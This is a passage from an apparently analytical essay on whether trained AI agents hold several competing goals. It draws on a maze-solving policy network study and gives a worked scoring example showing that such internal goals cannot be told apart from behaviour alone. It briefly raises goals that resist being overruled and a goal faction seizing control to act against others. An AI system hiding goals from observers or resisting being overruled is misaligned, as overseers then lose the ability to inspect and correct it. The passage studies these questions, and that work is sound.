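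More direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for it and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. This is some evidence that training can produce more than one goal in a network, with identifiable parts that serve one of them, but the study provides no evidence that the goals bargain, remember past concessions or resist being overruled.

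The same study found that the network represented its goal redundantly and in many places, which supports the objection that a network's goals may not be separable. If two goals depend on the same parts, a designer can't restore one faction's share, or inspect its terms, without affecting the other.

An observer can't determine how many factions an agent has from its choices alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the earlier factions A and B give options *a*, *b* and *c* total scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Two different factions with equal weights would produce the same totals if one scored the options 1, 1 and 0 and the other scored them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A single utility function could also assign these totals. The observer could tell these agents apart only by inspecting their internal workings or by finding a situation in which one faction gained enough control to act against the others.
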